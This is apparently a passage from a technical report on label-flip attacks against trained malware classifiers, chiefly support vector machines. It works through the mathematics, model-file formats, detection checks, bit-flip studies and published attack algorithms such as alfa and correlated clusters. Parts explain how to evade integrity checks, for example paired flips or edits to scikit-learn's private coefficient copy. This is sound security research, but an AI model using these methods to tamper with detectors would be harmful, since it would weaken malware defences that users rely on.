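# Label-flip attacks on stored features of trained classifiers, and the security of feature storage

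## How classifiers keep features and labels, and who can change them

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. A label-flip attack corrupts a classifier by replacing the category recorded for an example with a wrong one, while leaving the example's description unchanged. The best-known form takes place before training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of attacks on training data, notes that this helps the attacker because the altered examples contain nothing that looks strange. Some classifiers still use stored labelled examples after training, each time they make a prediction, so a changed label can change their output at once. These stores also hold detailed descriptions of files, people or transactions, so it matters who can read them as well as who can change them.

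### A malware detector

A malware classifier, for example, decides whether a file is malicious. Other software first turns the file into a fixed list of numbers, called features, such as its size, how random its bytes look, how often certain strings occur, and the entries in its header. The file's label is either "malicious" or "benign". Training fits the classifier to files with known labels, and the trained classifier then predicts the labels of new files.

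Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) published a dataset of this kind, *EMBER2024*, which covers 3,238,315 files in six formats, collected between September 2023 and December 2024, with 2,568 numbers for each file. Each file has one record in JSON, a plain-text format of named values, that holds both its features and its label. The label is 1 if the file is malicious. The dataset does not include the files, so a user who doubts a label has to get the file from elsewhere to check it.

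The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues label a file benign if no product detects anything on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if five or more products without known ties to each other detect it. They discard files that fall between. To get a malicious file labeled benign, an attacker without access to the dataset would need every product to miss it on the re-scan, while one who can write to the record needs to change only one character. Label-flip attacks assume the attacker has this write access, or something close to it.

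Labels also change for legitimate reasons. Of these files, 6,315 were not flagged by any product at first but were later flagged by enough products to be labeled malicious. A system that treated every changed label as tampering would raise a false alarm for each of them.

### The support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. That distance is the margin. Write xᵢ for the features of training file i, and yᵢ for its label, +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. In the simplest case the boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0, and training solves this problem:

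minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A smaller ‖w‖ means a wider margin. The slack ξᵢ measures how far file i falls short of its own side of the margin, and C sets how heavily training penalizes each unit of shortfall. With a high C, training tries to fit the boundary to every label, including the wrong ones. *Support Vector Machines*, a manual page for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, advises lowering C when the observations are noisy.

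A flat surface separates few real problems well, so most nonlinear machines use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The radial basis function kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if γ is large. The trained machine then computes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

and outputs "malicious" if f(x) is positive and "benign" if it is negative. Here x is the new file, xᵢ a training file, yᵢ its label and b a constant offset. The dual coefficient αᵢ is the weight that training gave to file i, somewhere between 0 and C. In effect each training file casts a vote for its own label, with a strength of αᵢ times its similarity to the new file. Training also forces Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ to be zero, so the malicious and the benign files carry equal total weight.

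Many of the coefficients are usually zero. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, sort the training examples by coefficient. An example with αᵢ = 0 is a reserve point, which lies beyond the margin on its correct side, and the trained machine does not need it. An example with αᵢ between 0 and C lies exactly on the margin, and one with αᵢ = C lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. They call only the examples on the margin "support vectors" and those with αᵢ = C "error vectors". From here on, this report follows the more common usage, which counts every example with a non-zero coefficient as a support vector because f(x) depends on all of them.

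scikit-learn's first example is small enough to work by hand. It trains a machine on two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and asks about a third, (2, 2). Call the first point benign and the second malicious, and choose γ = 0.5 and C = 10. The two training points have a similarity of exp(−1) ≈ 0.368. By symmetry their coefficients are equal and b is zero, and since both points sit exactly on the margin, where f is −1 or +1, each coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.368) ≈ 1.58. The new point has a similarity of 0.368 to the malicious point and 0.018 to the benign one, so

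f(2, 2) ≈ 1.58 × 0.368 − 1.58 × 0.018 ≈ 0.55

and the output is "malicious". The labels enter this sum only as the plus sign and the minus sign. Where software stores the product αᵢyᵢ as a single signed number, flipping a stored label means changing that sign.

With the linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x·x′, the support vectors combine into one weight vector, w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and the SVM needs only w and the offset b to predict. A detector built on the EMBER2024 features therefore needs 2,568 weights and an offset. The training labels helped determine those weights, but the model no longer contains any label that someone could edit.

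### Nearest neighbours and embeddings

A nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, builds no general model and "simply stores instances of the training data" (scikit-learn, *Nearest Neighbors*). For a new file, it finds the k closest stored files and outputs the label with the most votes. In scikit-learn, k is 5 by default, and votes can count equally or in inverse proportion to distance. This choice can change the result. If three malicious files lie at distance 4 from the new file and two benign files lie at distances 1 and 2, equal votes give "malicious" by three to two, but weighted votes give "benign" by 1.5 to 0.75.

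All of this depends on a meaningful measure of distance, which raw features often don't provide. A neural network can provide a better one. It processes an input through a series of layers, and the vector it computes at an intermediate layer is called the input's embedding. Training tends to bring the embeddings of inputs in the same class close together. Prasad and Chawla (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection*, computed several embeddings from an earlier EMBER release, including the 128 numbers just before the output of a malware classifier and the 8 numbers at the narrowest point of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and restore it. With its embeddings, over 80% of the nearest matches shared a label, compared with about 40% for ssdeep, a conventional method that compares files by blocks of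 bytes.

A linear classifier can assign a label to an embedding. It holds a weight vector w꜀ and an offset b꜀ for each class c, computes the score w꜀·z + b꜀ for the embedding z, and picks the class with the highest score. Dividing exp(score) for one class by the sum of exp(score) over all classes gives that class's probability. *MalTree* (2026), a study of how malware evolves, trains such a classifier, multinomial logistic regression, on finished embeddings to measure how much they reveal about a file's malware family. Other designs train the linear layer together with the network that produces the embeddings, so wrong labels can distort the embeddings as well as the linear layer's weights.

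Another option is to store a gallery of labelled embeddings and give each input the label of the nearest one. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying the family of a malware image. On the same collection, a kernel support vector machine scored 86%, a neural network with a linear output layer 91%, and a gallery 94%. Those differences are modest, and the gallery's main advantage is that it can add a new family without retraining. On 17 families that were not in the network's training data, the nearest gallery entry was of the right family 73.1% of the time. This is also a security weakness, because anyone who can write to the gallery can change the classifier's output without access to the neural network.

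### What each model keeps

| Model | What it keeps after training | What a changed label does at once | What it does after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel support vector machine | The support vectors, their labels and dual coefficients, the offset b and the kernel settings | Reverses the sign of that support vector's term in f(x); a reserve point's label has no effect | Training chooses new coefficients for all examples, so even a former reserve point can move the boundary |
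| Nearest-neighbour classifier | All the stored examples and their labels | Changes one vote for every input that has the example among its k nearest | Nothing further, unless a network that computes the embeddings also learns from the labels |
| Linear model reduced to one weight vector | The weights w and the offset b | Nothing | Training can produce different weights |
| Neural network | The weights of all its layers | Nothing | Training can change the weights in any layer, and with them the embeddings |

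The third column refers to the copy of the label that the model itself uses. If a support vector machine runs from its own file, editing the training database does not change its predictions until the next training run. Deployed systems also combine rows of the table. A neural network paired with a gallery keeps all its labels in the gallery rather than in its weights, so for this purpose it behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier.

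### Feature stores and vector databases

A feature store is a data system that keeps computed features and supplies them for both training and live predictions. IBM's *What is a feature store?*, a vendor's introduction, describes an offline store, which holds past feature values for training jobs, and an online store, which holds current values and returns them fast enough for live predictions. Keeping both in one system helps ensure that a feature means the same thing in training and in use. If two teams compute it in slightly different ways, the model's live inputs will differ from its training data, and its accuracy can drop. A malware detector's offline store would hold the feature rows of millions of past files, which a training job joins to their labels. Someone who alters a value in the online store can change a prediction at once, but this is an attack on features rather than a label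 flip, because the online store, as IBM describes it, holds feature values.

A vector database stores embeddings with attached data, such as a file's hash, a date or a label, and returns the entries nearest to a query. Comparing a query with every entry is slow in a large collection, so these systems build an index that finds near vectors quickly. Prasad and Chawla built one over their autoencoder's embeddings, and Deshagouni and colleagues searched their gallery with Facebook AI Similarity Search, a software library for such searches. When a program takes the majority label among the results, the database is working as a nearest-neighbour classifier. The label is an ordinary field, and editing it doesn't change the embedding, so every search still returns the same entries, but the edited entry now has the wrong label.

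### Four kinds of access and two kinds of flip

A person may be able to read data or to write it, and the data may be the training set or whatever the deployed classifier consults when it predicts. That makes four kinds of access:

- Read access to the training data exposes the examples and their labels, and helps an attacker work out which labels would do most harm if they were wrong.
- Write access to the training data gives control over what the next model learns.
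- Read access to what the deployed classifier consults can expose training data too, since support vectors are themselves training examples.
- Write access to what the deployed classifier consults can change its output immediately.

A well-run malware detector would keep its training data and deployed model apart. The analyst who corrects labels needs to write to the training data but doesn't need access to the model, and the scanning service only needs to read the model. In some designs this separation is impossible because the classifier uses the stored training data to make predictions. A nearest-neighbour classifier may work this way. Similarly, when a user supplies a custom kernel, scikit-learn's support vector machines keep a reference to the training array instead of a copy, and the manual warns of unexpected results if the array changes between training and prediction.

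An analyst has to choose how much access to assume the attacker has, and state it. Biggio and colleagues ask for this before any test, including which samples the attacker can modify and how many in each class. For label flips, that number is the flip budget, the largest number of labels the attacker can change. Biggio and colleagues also advise against relying on secrecy, and note that security studies often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features. Their own attack on training data requires control over the labels of the inserted examples, but they concede that an attacker may not have this control where trusted people assign the labels.

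Published classifications of attacks cover tampering before training better than tampering with the stored examples that a deployed classifier reads. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test inputs, control of the source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which covers whether the attacker controls the training labels. None is specific to stored examples that a deployed classifier reads. Editing a support vector comes closest to control of the model, because the vector's signed coefficient is one of the model's parameters. An edited gallery label is both training data and part of the model. NIST also leaves attacks on the platforms that run these systems to traditional cybersecurity, and many people would put an unauthorised edit to a live database in that category.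 The machine-learning team and the database team may therefore each assume that the other is responsible for preventing such edits.

A flip in storage changes a label that a trained classifier consults when it predicts, so it takes effect without retraining. A flip before retraining changes a label in training data and takes effect only when a model next trains on that data. The two attacks are different even when the same record holds the label. In a support vector machine, a flip in storage reverses one term of the sum and leaves all the coefficients at the values learned from the true labels. After a flip before retraining, the training procedure fits the whole boundary as if the wrong label were correct. Restoring the label repairs a flip in storage, but a model that has trained on a wrong label keeps the damage until someone retrains it on corrected data.

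Measurements of one attack therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect of the other. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), for instance, reports experiments with 20 flipped labels among 200 training examples, but the machines were trained after the flips. Its error rates do not show what the same 20 edits would do inside a machine already trained on the correct labels.

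## Changing labels inside a trained support vector machine

Flipping a stored label in a trained support vector machine changes only yᵢ in f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ k(xⱼ, x) + b. Anyone who has the model can therefore calculate the exact effect of a flip from this formula.

### The effect of one flipped label

Support vector i adds αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) to the sum. After the flip it adds the same amount with the opposite sign, so the new output is

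f′(x) = f(x) − 2αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

The factor of 2 arises because the flip removes the support vector's contribution to the correct class and adds an equal contribution to the wrong one. Deleting the support vector would change f by half as much. With the radial basis function kernel, the change is largest at xᵢ, where the similarity is 1 and f moves by 2αᵢ, and it shrinks with distance. Since αᵢ cannot exceed C, no single flip moves f by more than 2C.

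This kernel is also positive everywhere, so a flip moves f in the same direction for every input. Flipping a malicious label to benign lowers f, which can change an output from "malicious" to "benign" but never the reverse. The output changes exactly when f(x) was positive and smaller than 2αᵢ k(xᵢ, x). The linear kernel can be negative, so with that kernel a flip can raise f for some inputs and lower it for others.

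Each flip changes only its own term, so the effects of several flips add up, and we can calculate how many a given prediction would survive. The calculation sorts the support vectors that vote for the winning class by αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) and adds up twice each value, largest first, until the total exceeds |f(x)|. The number of values added is the number of flips needed to reverse the prediction. If the whole score comes from 40 equally strong votes, for example, 20 flips bring it to zero and the twenty-first reverses the output. The calculation is also a certificate, meaning a proof that the prediction stays the same under any attack with fewer flips than that number, but it covers only flips in storage.

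### A worked example

Take two training points on a line, one at −1 with a negative label and one at +1 with a positive label, and the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²). The two points have a similarity of e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0183. As with scikit-learn's two points, b is zero and the coefficients are equal. Each is 1/(1 − 0.0183) ≈ 1.0187, provided C is at least that large. Flipping the negative label gives

f(−1): from −1 to −1 + 2 × 1.0187 ≈ 1.04

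f(+1): from 1 to 1 + 2 × 1.0187 × 0.0183 ≈ 1.04

The output changes by 2.04 at the flipped point and by only 0.04 at the other one. But both support vectors now contribute positive terms to the output, so the machine classifies every number on the line as positive.

Flipping a label does less damage in a machine with more support vectors. Adding a negative point at −2 and a positive one at +2 and retraining gives coefficients of about 0.747 for the inner points and 0.725 for the outer ones, with b still zero. Flipping the label at −1 now moves f(−1) from −1 to 0.49, but f(−2) only from −1 to −0.45, because the support vector at −2 still contributes a negative term. The boundary moves from 0 to about −1.5, so inputs between those two values get the wrong label and all others keep the right one.

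A wider kernel spreads the damage further. In the two-point example, switching to the wider kernel exp(−0.1(x − x′)²) raises both coefficients to about 3.03, and flipping the negative label then moves f(+1) from 1 to 5.07. Some common settings produce wide kernels. Debian's *_base.py*, a copy of the scikit-learn source code for these machines, includes an "auto" option that sets γ to one divided by the number of features. Suppose a malware detector uses this option with 215 yes-or-no features. The squared distance between two files is the number of features on which they differ, which is at most 215, so their similarity never falls below e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. Flipping a single label with a coefficient of 1 would move f by at least 0.74 for every file.

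### Checking the sum of the coefficients

Training leaves the sum Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ at zero. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses this condition to design attacks that need retraining, but a defender can also use it to easily check a stored model for flipped labels, without the training data or a copy of the original model. Flipping the label yᵢ changes the sum by −2αᵢ yᵢ. In the example with two points, the sum was 1.0187 − 1.0187 = 0, and flipping the negative label makes it about 2.04.

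The test works well against a single flip. A checker has to tolerate a small discrepancy because of rounding, but a flip changes the sum by 2αᵢ, and with the radial basis function kernel it changes f by at most 2αᵢ at any input. A single flip that goes undetected therefore changes every output by less than the tolerance.

Two flips can defeat this check by leaving the sum at zero. If both labels in the example change, f changes sign everywhere and every prediction reverses, but the sum is still zero. Flipping the labels of any two support vectors from opposite classes with equal coefficients also leaves the sum unchanged. Such pairs are often easy to find, because many support vectors can share the maximum coefficient, C. The FAQ for LIBSVM, the library that scikit-learn uses to train these machines, shows a sample training run with 132 support vectors, 107 of which have the coefficient C.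 Flipping one of these from each class leaves the sum unchanged, unless the user has set different penalties for the two classes.

A stricter checker could use another training condition, which is that yᵢ f(xᵢ) equals 1 for every support vector on the margin. After the single flip in the example, this product is 1.04 at both points, a much weaker signal than a sum of 2.04. No test of this kind can detect an attacker who reverses both the sign of b and all the labels. The result is the machine that training would have produced from reversed labels, so it satisfies every condition that an untampered model does. Detecting it requires something from outside the model, such as a few files whose labels are certain or a digital signature on the original model file.

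### Where a model file keeps the label

A LIBSVM model file starts with the settings and a list of class names. Each line after that describes one support vector and, in a two-class machine, begins with the product αᵢ yᵢ. The library's MATLAB interface also returns the class names and coefficients in separate fields (LIBSVM documentation, 2009). SVMlight stores the product at the start of each support vector's line in a plain-text file (*svm light faq*), and R users get the product too (Meyer, 2024, *svm() internals*).

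A trained support vector machine stores label information in two places. The sign of a support vector's coefficient determines which side of the decision boundary it pushes predictions toward, and the list of class names determines what each side is called. Swapping the two class names reverses every prediction without changing the coefficients, which still sum to zero.

| Edit to the two-point machine | f(−1) | f(+1) | Output at −1 | Output at +1 | Σ αᵢ yᵢ |
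|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 | negative | positive | 0 |
| Negative label flipped | 1.04 | 1.04 | positive | positive | 2.04 |
| Both labels flipped | 1 | −1 | positive | negative | 0 |
| Class names swapped | −1 | 1 | positive | negative | 0 |

According to LIBSVM's FAQ, the class that appears first in the training data becomes the positive one, so the sign of a coefficient doesn't identify the class by itself. If the classes are named 5 and 10 and an example of class 10 came first, a support vector with a positive coefficient belongs to class 10. Anyone who compares a model with its training labels therefore has to read the model's list of class names as well as the signs.

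LIBSVM's file layout allows one more test because it lists the support vectors class by class. In a machine with two classes, all the coefficients in a group should have the same sign. One flipped sign breaks this pattern, and so does a pair of flips that cancel in the sum. An attacker who knows the layout can evade the test by moving the edited lines into the other group and correcting the counts. The test doesn't work for SVMlight, which lists its support vectors in random order.

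scikit-learn adds a complication of its own. For two classes it keeps two copies of the coefficients with opposite signs: a public one called dual_coef_, which users can inspect, and a private one called _dual_coef_, which it uses for predictions. Editing the public copy changes no prediction. Editing the private copy changes predictions while the public one still looks correct, so a check on the public copy would miss the attack. The same goes for linear kernels, because scikit-learn's kernel-based classifier predicts from the support vectors even when the kernel is linear. It calculates the weight vector that it shows to users separately, from the public copy. A linear machine is free of stored labels only if someone has actually reduced it to its weights and discarded the rest.

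If an attacker can change only single bits, the effect depends on the number format. A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, and changing that bit negates the number exactly, which is equivalent to flipping the label. Some systems save space by rounding parameters to 8-bit integers, usually in two's complement, where the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. Turning on the top bit of a coefficient of 100 gives 100 − 128 = −28, so the support vector now counts toward the wrong class, but with about a quarter of its former strength. A coefficient of 10 becomes −118, so a support vector that had little influence now has some of the most in the machine. Rounding also moves the sum of the coefficients slightly away from zero, so a check that the sum is zero has to allow for a small error in an 8-bit model.

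### What experiments have measured

In *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, Raghapur and Stamp (2026) changed single bits in trained support vector machines and measured the loss of accuracy. They used Drebin, a collection of 15,036 Android apps, of which 6,412 are malware. Each app has 215 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for permission to read text messages. They trained on 9,622 apps, used 2,406 to choose which bits to change, and kept 3,008 for testing.

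They compared three machines:

- The linear machine has one weight for each of the 215 features. Its accuracy before any tampering was 0.9871.
- The "explicit" kernel machine describes each app by its similarity to 300 randomly chosen training apps and learns one weight for each similarity. Its accuracy was 0.9867.
- The "true" kernel machine keeps support vectors and dual coefficients, as in the formula for f(x). Its accuracy was 0.9907.

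They rounded the parameters to 8 bits, then searched for the most harmful bit changes. At each step, they changed every candidate bit in turn, measured the accuracy, and kept only the most damaging change. They adapted this search from Progressive Bit Search, a neural-network method that had collapsed an image classifier's accuracy by changing 13 of its 93 million bits.

The linear machine's accuracy fell quickly, from about 0.987 to 0.942 after one bit was changed, 0.795 after two, 0.618 after three, 0.576 after four and 0.574 after five. Benign apps make up 57.4% of the collection, so the damaged detector was probably labelling nearly every app benign. The five changed bits were a tiny fraction of the model's 1,720 (215 weights of 8 bits each).

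The true kernel machine stayed close to its original accuracy through many changes and then declined gradually. Raghapur and Stamp explain that its decisions depend on many support vectors, so no single coefficient matters much. They found the explicit machine less robust. They plot the loss per change for both machines but give no numbers in the text.

None of these results measures the effect of a label flip. The linear and explicit machines store weights but no labels, and the search on the linear machine mostly changed the weights of a few features related to interprocess communication. Only the true kernel machine stores labels, as the signs of its dual coefficients, and the search there excluded the sign bits, so it could strengthen or weaken a support vector's vote but not reverse it.

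Raghapur and Stamp scaled the coefficients to lie between −127 and 127, so the biggest change that a single bit can make, excluding the sign bit, is 64. Flipping the label of a support vector at the top of the range changes its coefficient from 127 to −127, a change of 254, about four times as much. The true kernel machine's resistance in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of how it would stand up to label flips. Many support vectors share each decision, which explains the resistance and should also help against label flips, but how much it would help is unknown.

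Raghapur and Stamp also conclude that older kinds of models may be more vulnerable to this tampering than neural networks. Their result for the linear machine fits that conclusion, but their result for the true kernel machine does not. They report knowing of no earlier study of bit changes in support vector machines, so for now the evidence is one paper on one collection of apps. Repeating their search with the sign bits included would be a simple way to measure flips in storage directly.

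### Whether an attacker who can edit the model has already won

One objection is that an attacker who can edit the model doesn't need to flip labels, because they could replace the whole model. Many scikit-learn users save models in Python's pickle format, and loading a malicious pickle file can run any code, which is far worse than a wrong prediction.

In November 2020, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published CVE-2020-28975, a report that a crafted model file could crash LIBSVM as used in scikit-learn. The file had to contain a very large value in _n_support, the private attribute that holds the number of support vectors in each class. scikit-learn's developers objected that this can happen only if an application breaks the library's rules by changing a private attribute. NVD records the entry as disputed and lists scikit-learn versions from 0.23.2 up to, but not including,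 1.0.1 as affected.

Those who assessed the report also disagreed about how an attacker would gain access. A copy of the original advisory on Vulners describes a local attack through a specially crafted file. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2020-28975*, NIST scored it 7.5 out of 10 as a network attack that requires no privileges. NIST based the score on the crash alone, with no effect on data integrity.

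scikit-learn did add a safeguard, in spite of the objection. Before each prediction from ordinary, non-sparse data, the code now compares the recorded number of support vectors with the number actually present, and stops with an error if they differ. This prevents the crash but not a label flip, because changing the sign of a coefficient leaves both numbers alone. The code also checks that the coefficients are finite, but only at the end of training, and a flipped coefficient would pass that as well.

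The objection holds for pickle files and for any system that verifies a signature on the whole model before loading it. Such a system doesn't need a separate check for labels, because the signature check detects a flipped sign as well as it detects a replaced model. The objection is weaker for formats that hold only numbers, such as LIBSVM's text files. An attacker who can write to one of these files can control the classifier's output without being able to run code. The attacker could still replace the whole model, but a flip is harder to notice. In the example with four points, one flip changed the output only between −1.5 and 0, so the classifier would pass a routine accuracy test with few inputs in that range. This advantage matters only where the defender relies on such tests.

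An attacker can also change a model in memory without write access to its file. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), a study of sign-bit changes in neural networks, assumes an attacker who can alter stored parameters but has no data and cannot run the model.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* lists routes that include rootkits, malicious firmware, tampering with a graphics processor's cache, and voltages that flip bits. The objection still applies to some of these, since an attacker with a rootkit already controls the machine.

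An attacker can alter a model without otherwise compromising the computer. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The program needs neither special privileges nor permission to access the memory it damages. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes Rowhammer attacks on neural networks on a real computer with up-to-date software and memory designed to resist Rowhammer. The attacking program did not read the model file or know any parameter values. The median attack reduced four language models to chance accuracy (25% on the test used) and cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 96% to 21%.

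Flipping a chosen label with Rowhammer would be much harder than the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, which succeeded because it accepted a flip at any bit within a small group of sensitive parameters. For memory with very few weak cells, they put the probability of hitting one exact bit at 0.26%, compared with at least 94.8% for hitting any bit in the group. Flipping a chosen label requires hitting the sign bit of a particular coefficient. An attacker willing to flip any label has better odds, since one bit in 64 of a double-precision coefficient is its sign, but can't choose which predictions to change. Abumandour and colleagues tested only neural networks, so they did not establish whether Rowhammer can flip labels in a running support vector machine.

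## Flipping training labels before a support vector machine is retrained

An attacker who cannot reach a trained support vector machine may still be able to change the labels used to train its next version. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give two examples of systems that take labels from the public. In a collaborative spam filter, anyone with an account can mark messages as spam or legitimate. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, asks users to check its decisions on the files they submit. Retraining chooses new coefficients for every example, so the formula for a flip in storage cannot be used to predict the effect of these wrong labels.

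### The attacker's problem

Write y for the true labels, z for the labels after tampering, and f_z for the machine that training produces from z. The attacker has a flip budget of L and faces this problem:

choose z to maximise the error of f_z on correctly labelled data, where z differs from y in at most L places

The attacker doesn't know which files the detector will meet later. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues therefore use the training files, with their true labels, as a stand-in, and maximise

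V(z, y) = ½‖w_z‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f_z(xᵢ))

This is the quantity that training minimises, except that the machine has been trained on the false labels z and the sum is computed with the true labels y.

In this two-level problem, the attacker picks a set of labels at the upper level, and the defender trains a support vector machine on them at the lower level. The attacker has to train a new machine to evaluate each candidate set.

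A small example shows why the existing machine is a poor guide to which labels to flip. Suppose a machine with a linear kernel and C = 1 is trained on four points on a line, with negative labels at −3 and −1 and positive labels at +1 and +3. Training gives f(x) = x. The inner two points are the support vectors, and the outer two are reserve points. An attacker with one flip might choose the point at −1, since the boundary depends on it. Retraining then gives f(x) = x + 2, which moves the boundary from 0 to −2, and only inputs between those values get the wrong label. Flipping the point at −3 does far more damage, even though its coefficient in the original machine is zero. No single boundary can now separate the two classes, and the solution with the lowest total penalty is w = 0 and b = 1, so the retrained machine classifies every input as positive.

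An attacker can try every combination of flips on four points, but this becomes impractical for larger sets. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 training examples, which meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program after it had run for a month on a 12-core workstation.

The problem is NP-hard, so a cleverer search is unlikely to solve it exactly. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Flips in storage are easier to plan because their effects add up. When labels are flipped before retraining, each flip can change the effects of all the others, so the attacker has to evaluate whole sets. But NP-hardness applies only to finding the best set, and an attacker may be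 content with a good one.

### Four ways to choose the flips

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov began this line of work in 2011 with *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, which they called a preliminary investigation. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert followed in 2012 with an attack based on optimisation. Members of both groups then wrote *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (first published in 2015, though one copy is dated 2022), which revises the two earlier attacks and adds two new ones.

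**alfa.** The 2012 attack, whose name stands for "adversarial label flip attack", replaces the two-level problem with a single minimisation. The attacker seeks labels that fit the original machine badly and some other machine well, because training on those labels will tend to produce the other machine. For each file i, let ξᵢ⁰ be the original machine's loss if the label stays the same and ξᵢ¹ its loss if the label flips:

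ξᵢ⁰ = max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) and ξᵢ¹ = max(0, 1 + yᵢ f(xᵢ))

Let εᵢ⁰ and εᵢ¹ be the same two losses for the new machine, and let qᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise. The attacker then minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [(1 − qᵢ)(εᵢ⁰ − ξᵢ⁰) + qᵢ(εᵢ¹ − ξᵢ¹)], subject to Σᵢ qᵢ ≤ L

The yes-or-no choice for each label still makes this too hard to solve exactly, so alfa lets qᵢ take any value from 0 to 1 and alternates between two easier problems:

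1. It holds the new machine fixed and finds the best q. This is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear.
2. It holds q fixed and trains a new machine. This is a quadratic program, like ordinary training, except that every file appears twice, once with each label, with weights 1 − qᵢ and qᵢ.

Once the values settle, alfa flips the L labels with the largest qᵢ. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that this usually takes 5 to 10 rounds, and about three seconds in total for 300 training examples.

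When every flip counts equally toward the limit, solving the linear program only requires ranking the files by (ξᵢ¹ − ξᵢ⁰) − (εᵢ¹ − εᵢ⁰) and taking the top L. The new machine's losses start at zero, so the first round picks the files farthest from the original boundary on the correct side. Later rounds replace some of them with files whose false labels the new machine fits better.

The "cr" in **alfa-cr** stands for "continuous relaxation". This attack temporarily treats labels as real numbers, so a label can be 0.3 as well as +1 or −1. The attacker can then calculate how fast V rises as each label changes, and move all the labels a small step in the direction that raises V.

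Every label change also changes the coefficients, which makes the attack harder to compute. To calculate the new coefficients, the attack adapts a technique that Biggio and colleagues used in 2012 to design poisoned training examples. The technique assumes that, after a small enough label change, reserve points keep a coefficient of 0, examples at the maximum coefficient C stay there, and examples on the margin stay on it. These conditions give a set of linear equations for the new coefficients and offset. The assumption fails after larger changes, so the attack retrains the machine after each step. At regular intervals, it converts the gradual label changes into real flips, choosing the labels that have moved farthest from their true values. It allows one more flip each time until it reaches L.

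In these equations, a reserve point's label is always multiplied by the point's coefficient, which is zero. The gradient with respect to that label is therefore also zero, and alfa-cr can't select the point until retraining on altered labels gives it a nonzero coefficient. In the four-point example, the attack could at first change only the labels at −1 and +1, and would miss the more damaging flip at −3.

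**Alfa-tilt**, the revised form of the 2011 attack, flips labels to rotate the boundary as far as possible. The rotation is measured by the angle between the weight vectors before and after the attack, w and w′, which can be calculated with any kernel. The same researchers had earlier linked this angle to robustness against label flips, assuming that the data are spread evenly through the feature space.

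To choose candidates, the attacker draws a random boundary and gives each file the score

vᵢ = αᵢ/C − 0.1 sᵢ − 0.1 rᵢ

Here sᵢ measures how far the file lies on the correct side of the original boundary, and rᵢ does the same for the random one, both scaled to a maximum of 1. The attacker flips the L files with the lowest scores, retrains, and records the angle, then repeats this with other random boundaries and keeps the flips that gave the largest angle. (The printed formula maximises the cosine of the angle, which would select the smallest rotation, but the text makes clear that the largest is intended.) The labels of the chosen files tend to agree with the random boundary, so flipping them pushes the retrained boundary in the same direction, toward the reverse of the random one.

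The weights of 0.1 are small enough that the coefficient usually decides the ranking. For example, a reserve point with s = 0.5 and r = −0.5 scores 0, while a support vector with a coefficient of 0.3C, s = 0.2 and the best possible r of 1 scores 0.18. The attack flips the reserve point first because its score is lower.

The **correlated clusters** attack comes closest to trial and error. It starts with several randomly chosen single flips, each of which starts a "cluster", a set of flips that may do more harm together. It tries changes to each cluster, retraining every time and counting the errors on the correctly labelled training set, then applies the change that raises the count most. If a cluster exceeds the budget, the attack reverses its least useful flip. It discards the worst clusters along the way and keeps the best set so far. For each new cluster it tests about L randomly chosen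 further changes, so with a budget of L = 20, each step takes about 20 training runs.

### Results on artificial data

The experiments compare these attacks with three simple baselines. Random flipping chooses labels by chance. Nearest-first flips the labels of the examples closest to the boundary, which Xiao, Xiao and Eckert liken to a careless labeller who gets difficult cases wrong. Farthest-first flips the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary, as a malicious labeller might.

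Xiao, Biggio and colleagues trained support vector machines on 200 two-dimensional points and tested them on 800 others, with C = 1 and γ = 0.5. In the most striking case, the two classes were separated by a parabola and the machine used a radial basis function kernel. Flipping 20 labels with the correlated clusters attack raised the test error from 2.5% to 21.75%. They also cite a theoretical lower bound of 2η on the test error under adversarial label noise, where η is the fraction of wrong labels. With 10% of the labels flipped, the bound is 20%, close to the measured error. The agreement may be a coincidence, because such bounds describe the hardest possible data.

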